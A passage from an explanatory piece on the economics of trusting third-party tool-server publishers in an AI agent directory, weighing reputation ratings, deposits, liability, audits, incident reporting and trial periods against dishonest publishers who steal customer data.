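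An owner can also sell the token, and the agent's ratings go with it. An attacker could therefore buy a good record instead of faking one, much as the buyer of a tool server takes over its place on customers' allowlists.

Xiong and colleagues recommend fixed scales, a median instead of an average, proof of payment with each rating, and limits on the influence of accounts funded from the same source. They haven't tested these changes. A median would stop one extreme rating from deciding the result, but a large group of false reviewers could still decide it. Proof of payment would help less than it seems to, because a publisher could pay its own agent from a second account and get most of the money back.

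### Deposits, liability, audits and incident reports

A directory could require each publisher to pay a deposit and forfeit it after a proven betrayal. If a betrayal would bring in G, the deposit has to be at least

G − dv/(1 − d)

Suppose G is $150,000 and d is 0.99. A publisher earning $1,000 a month would need to deposit $51,000. One earning $10,000 a month would need no deposit, because its future income is worth more than the theft. A newcomer earning $100 a month would need to deposit $140,100, and at 5% interest, tying up that much money would cost about $7,000 a year, nearly six times its income. A newcomer with few customers can usually steal less, so it would be fairer to base the deposit on how much sensitive data a publisher can reach.

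Friedman and Resnick found a similar problem with entry fees. A fee high enough to deter rich cheats can exclude honest people with little money. Unlike a fee, a deposit goes back to honest publishers, but someone has to decide when a publisher has forfeited it. Anthropic charges nothing for a directory listing and says it never will. This helps small publishers, but it also means dishonest publishers have no deposit to lose.

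Liability lets a publisher start without paying upfront. A 2025 version of Anthropic's directory terms requires publishers to cover Anthropic for claims arising from their servers. Those terms don't protect the accounting firm, which needs its own contract with the invoice company. A contract is also worth little against an anonymous developer or a company with no assets. If the firm therefore demands insurance, small publishers will find it harder to compete.

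An independent audit can find careless code and some deliberate traps that neither stars nor a functional test would reveal. But an audit covers only one version of a server, and the publisher of a remote server can change the server the next day. Auditing a simple server costs about the same whether it has three customers or 3,000, so the cost per customer is far higher for a newcomer. A directory could reduce this burden by paying for one audit and sharing the results with every customer.

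Incident reporting is probably the remedy that burdens honest newcomers least, because they have no incidents to report. A shared public record would warn the accounting firm when another customer catches a publisher stealing. It would also raise the chance that customers discover a theft, a change worth $49,500 in the earlier example. Someone would have to check the evidence, or competitors could ruin a publisher with false reports. The record would also need to be tied to the people or company responsible, because a banned developer can open another free account.

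The firm can also reduce what a new publisher could gain from a betrayal. It might let the invoice company's server handle only published price lists for six months before sending it any customer data. An honest newcomer loses some business during this trial. The trial also doesn't stop a thief who is willing to wait, so the firm still needs to limit the data in each call afterward.
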